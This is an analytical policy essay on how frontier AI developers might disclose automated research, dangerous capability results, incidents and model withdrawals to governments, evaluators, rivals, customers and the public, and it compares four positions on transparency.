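Developers increasingly use their own models to write code and run experiments for the next models. OpenAI wrote in September that AI agents could do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days, but that AI systems were not yet improving themselves without people. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see the early stages of a loop in which AI speeds up its own development, while others see something more mundane.

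The federal government may learn more about how companies use AI to develop new models. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published in August, proposes requiring companies to disclose this use. DiMolfetta (2026) reported on the proposal in October in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*. The requirement would apply to companies that have started training a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

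The group gives three reasons for singling out automated research. First, it could speed up every other danger, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and outpace officials' updates to their standards. Second, people oversee less of the work as automation grows, so the government should set up reporting before the need is greatest. Third, companies hold the evidence on whether automation leads to runaway progress or stalls, and they have reasons to keep it private.

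The proposal copies how listed American companies report to investors. Each developer would file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it had automated its research. The four-day deadline resembles the rule for cyber incidents, which Strauss and colleagues date to 2023, except that it would run from discovery. That would leave less room for delay, although a company would still have to judge which changes are material.

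The filings would rely on figures that an auditor can check, mainly the share of computing power used for work AI does on its own in each of four categories. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours the AI had saved researchers, but only as a supplement. They would also report how many of the AI's outputs people had reviewed, and whether the reviewers had the time, information and authority to step in.

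Suppose agents make 10,000 changes to a company's research code in a quarter, and staff check a random 500 of them, or 5%. If 20 of the changes contain a serious fault, the chance that the sample includes none of them is about 0.95^20, or 36%. An official who knows that staff check 5% of changes can ask whether that is enough, but can't tell from that figure whether they spent an hour or ten seconds on each one. This is why the group also wants evidence on the speed and volume of the work.

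Americans for Responsible Innovation would give the public much less. Companies would publish summaries only for the category covering safety, evaluation and oversight, because it is less commercially sensitive and more useful to outsiders than the rest. The government would publish a combined report each year. With only a handful of companies covered, an average might obscure one worrying case, while a detailed breakdown might identify the company. To avoid discouraging honesty, the proposal would not penalize developers for a truthful disclosure alone, but it would penalize knowingly false statements.

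The main objection concerns measurement. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, published a marked-up copy in which it argued that the most important requirements depend on things that don't exist yet, including metrics for AI that improves itself and a body of certified assessors. This criticism also applies in part to the advocacy group's plan. Developers can already measure computing power, but separating work that AI did "on its own" from work that a person directed is harder, and two companies could draw the line in different places. The advocacy group would leave such rules to regulators.

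The government also needs staff who can read the filings. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Without such staff, even good quarterly filings would fail the second test. Congress may take up the idea anyway. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is adding disclosure and audit requirements for self-improving AI to her FRONTIER Act. Her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

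### Telling rival developers

Disclosing risks to competitors is awkward because they understand a technical warning better than almost anyone but can also profit from it. The main channel between the leading American companies is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members agreed to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities. Barrett and colleagues suggest that developers share the security details they leave out of public documents with auditors or with information-sharing organisations, which security teams in many industries use to warn each other.

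A useful warning describes the failure, how the company found it and what reduced it. It can leave out training methods, prices and launch dates, which would help a competitor without making its models safer. But even a bare warning can reveal that a company's model has a dangerous new ability, and a rival that learns this may test its own models more carefully or hurry to catch up.

Private channels reach only their members, and outsiders can't tell how well they work. As far as published accounts show, OpenAI's public announcement led Anthropic to check its records in July, even though both companies belong to the Forum. After the attack, according to the Russian magazine Profile, Nvidia helped form a broader Open Secure AI Alliance of more than 100 organisations to write shared standards for protecting AI agents. Standards take time to write, so the alliance won't replace quick warnings.

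### Release, use and withdrawal

When a model is released, businesses decide whether to adopt it, users decide whether to trust it, and researchers decide which claims to check. Publishing the evaluation results that day suits all three groups. Governments and outside evaluators need the results earlier, because a developer is unlikely to change a finished product on launch day.

The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill before the US House, would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, set one standard for what developers must tell the agency and another for what they must tell the public (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the public information would include known limitations, a version history and a summary of test results.

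During use, the most valuable disclosures are about changes to the model. According to WGMD's *Senator Coons Joins Bipartisan Effort to Increase AI Transparency*, a Senate bill would require companies to update their disclosures whenever they release a new model or substantially change an existing one.

Withdrawal gets the least attention. Customers affected by the 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's models needed a reason, an expected date and a way to get the service back. Researchers need companies to keep some access to retired models open, because otherwise nobody can repeat the published tests on them.

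### Actors and stages

The table shows the disclosure most likely to help each actor at each stage. L marks a disclosure the law requires in at least one place, V marks one that at least one company makes voluntarily, and P marks a proposal. P* marks an idea that follows from the four tests but, as far as published sources show, has not been formally proposed. A dash means the actor has no clear decision to make yet.

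| Actor | Planning | Training | Internal deployment | Release | Use | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | Notice that a model will pass the computing threshold (L, EU) | Development activity and red-team results (P) | Risk summaries (L, California); filings on automated research (P) | Test records on request (L, EU); early access (V, US) | Serious incidents (L, EU and California) | Reason for withdrawal (P*) |
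| Outside evaluators | Thresholds, before testing (P) | Unfinished versions to test (P*) | Unredacted risk reports (V) | Model without safeguards (V) | Records for yearly audits (L, Illinois from 2028) | Access for repeat tests (P*) |
| Rival developers | – | – | Dangerous behaviour and what reduced it (V) | The public report | New attacks and misuse (V) | Faults that other models may share (V) |
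| Business customers | – | – | Delay to a promised release (P*) | Intended tasks and permitted uses (L, EU) | Changes to the model (V, by contract) | End date and replacement (V, by contract) |
| Users | – | – | – | Main limitations (V) | That they are dealing with AI (L, EU) | End date (V) |
| Investors | Reliance on high-risk uses (P) | – | Delay or incident, if material (L, US) | Effect on revenue, if material (L, US) | Incident, if material (L, US) | Lost revenue, if material (L, US) |
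| Public and civil society | Safety framework (L, California) | – | Summary of safety tests and human oversight (P) | Risk summaries (L, California); training-data summary (L, EU) | Yearly incident figures (L, California from 2027) | Reason for a government restriction (P) |

### One dangerous result and six recipients

Suppose a developer plans to release a model in six weeks, and about 300 of its staff already use it. In a study, 20 novices try a harmless version of a dangerous laboratory task with the model and the internet, and 20 others try it with the internet alone. Fourteen of the first group succeed, compared with five of the second, a difference of 45 percentage points (approximate 95% interval 17 to 73). The model very probably helps novices with the task, but how much it helps is uncertain.

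The safety team gets everything on the same day, including the transcripts, the marking guide and a list of the steps where the model helped most. The team has to decide within hours whether the 300 staff should keep their access and whether the model's weights are secure.

The company tells a specialist at a government AI institute about the result within three days. The first message covers the kind of threat, the size of the effect, who can use the model and how the company protects it. The specialist can read the hazardous details in a secure room if they affect the government's response. The three-day deadline comes from a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October. According to Mehr News Agency, an Iranian outlet relaying Reuters, the bill would require independent evaluators to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their work. Current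 law might not require the company to report this quickly. Nobody has been harmed, so California's incident rules probably wouldn't apply, and the state might learn of the result only from the next summary of internal risks.

The outside evaluator starts in the first week with the unrestricted model, the study plan and the raw results. It needs enough time to repeat the important parts of the study before the company decides on release. Suppose the company adds safeguards and repeats the study with 20 new novices, and six succeed, only one more than in the group without the model. The confidence interval for the difference is about −23 to +33 percentage points. The evaluator should report that the safeguards seem to help, but that the study is too small to show that they have removed the danger.

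The company tells rival developers in the second week, once the evaluator has confirmed the first result. It describes the general kind of task the model helped with, the kind of study that revealed this and the safeguard that reduced it, but withholds the prompts and laboratory steps. If a rival is about to publish the weights of a similar model, the company should warn that rival on the same day it tells the government, because nobody can recall published weights.

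A business customer needs to hear only about changes that affect it. For example, a vaccine maker with a contract for the new model should learn of a launch delay immediately. Before adopting the model, it should also learn that the safeguards will block some legitimate questions and how its scientists can apply for wider access.

The public gets an account on release day. It describes the threat in general terms and includes both studies with their sizes and intervals, the safeguards, and the evaluator's signed statement about the withheld details. Publishing earlier would draw attention to an ability the company hadn't yet built safeguards for, and most people could do nothing to protect themselves. If the company keeps the model for its own use and never releases it, a fixed deadline, perhaps 90 days after the result, would ensure that the public still gets the account. A theft of the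 weights would justify telling the public immediately.

### Public by default

The four positions differ mainly over who must justify an exception. A public-by-default policy makes companies explain why they withheld something. Representative Don Beyer, a Democrat from Virginia, comes close to this view. In FedScoop's *Lawmakers want FTC to take on ‘black box’ AI foundation models*, he argues that users need more information to decide whether to trust a model for a particular purpose, especially when bias could deny them a home, a loan or the right medical care. He also co-sponsored the House bill that divides information between the FTC and the public, so he accepts some limits on public disclosure.

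The best objection to public disclosure by default is that a company can't take back what it has published. This matters most for hazardous details and research methods. It matters little for question counts, test settings and confidence intervals, so the case for publishing these by default is stronger than the case against.

### Tiers by recipient

Allison-Hope and Wallace think no single report can meet every reader's needs. They also want disclosures on a regular, predictable schedule, so that people have the information when they make decisions. This position fits the four tests best, and the invented case follows it.

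However, someone has to decide which readers get which version. If the developer decides, a campaign group may get a reassuring summary while the awkward facts go to people who have signed confidentiality agreements. The invented case has the same weakness, since the company decides that the public can wait. An outside evaluator could check that the versions are consistent, but this wouldn't help people who never realised a decision affected them, such as rejected job applicants.

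### Confidential to government

Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, heads the task force on advanced AI that President Trump set up in October. He told an interviewer that the government needs a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies, so that officials stay informed without holding up development. The White House has asked one of the group's members to work out how laboratories should warn the government early about breaches and other problems, according to Reuters' *Le groupe de travail américain sur l'IA trace la voie*. Companies will probably say more in private, but Clayton's group is also considering mandatory incident reports, so he doesn't want to rely on goodwill alone.

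De Mooy's reply is the strongest: nobody can correct or trust a system that reports nothing. She wants figures on reviews published. She would also require officials who restrict a model to tell the public promptly and give a reason, and to notify an inspector general or Congress if they fail to report at all. Her conditions would do little harm to security, and without them the public can't tell whether anyone read a company's warning.

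### Minimal mandatory disclosure

The American Enterprise Institute, which wants regulation to start with mandatory transparency, is the clearest proponent of a short list of legally required disclosures. Companies have a practical reason to agree, since Bloomberg Government's *Lawmakers Push a Bipartisan AI Rules Bill* reported that they want one federal rule in place of several state ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's objection to untested metrics also supports a short list, because a law that requires metrics nobody can calculate reliably will produce untrustworthy numbers.

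But a short list leaves out whatever its drafters didn't foresee. The Hugging Face attack, for example, fell below California's threshold for an incident. A federal list that also overrode state laws would make such gaps harder to fill. Waiting for better metrics is also risky if, as Americans for Responsible Innovation argues, people will oversee less of the research by the time the metrics are ready. Its blueprint would write the broad categories of disclosure into law, let a regulator set and revise the measurement rules, and end the scheme after nine years unless Congress renewed it.
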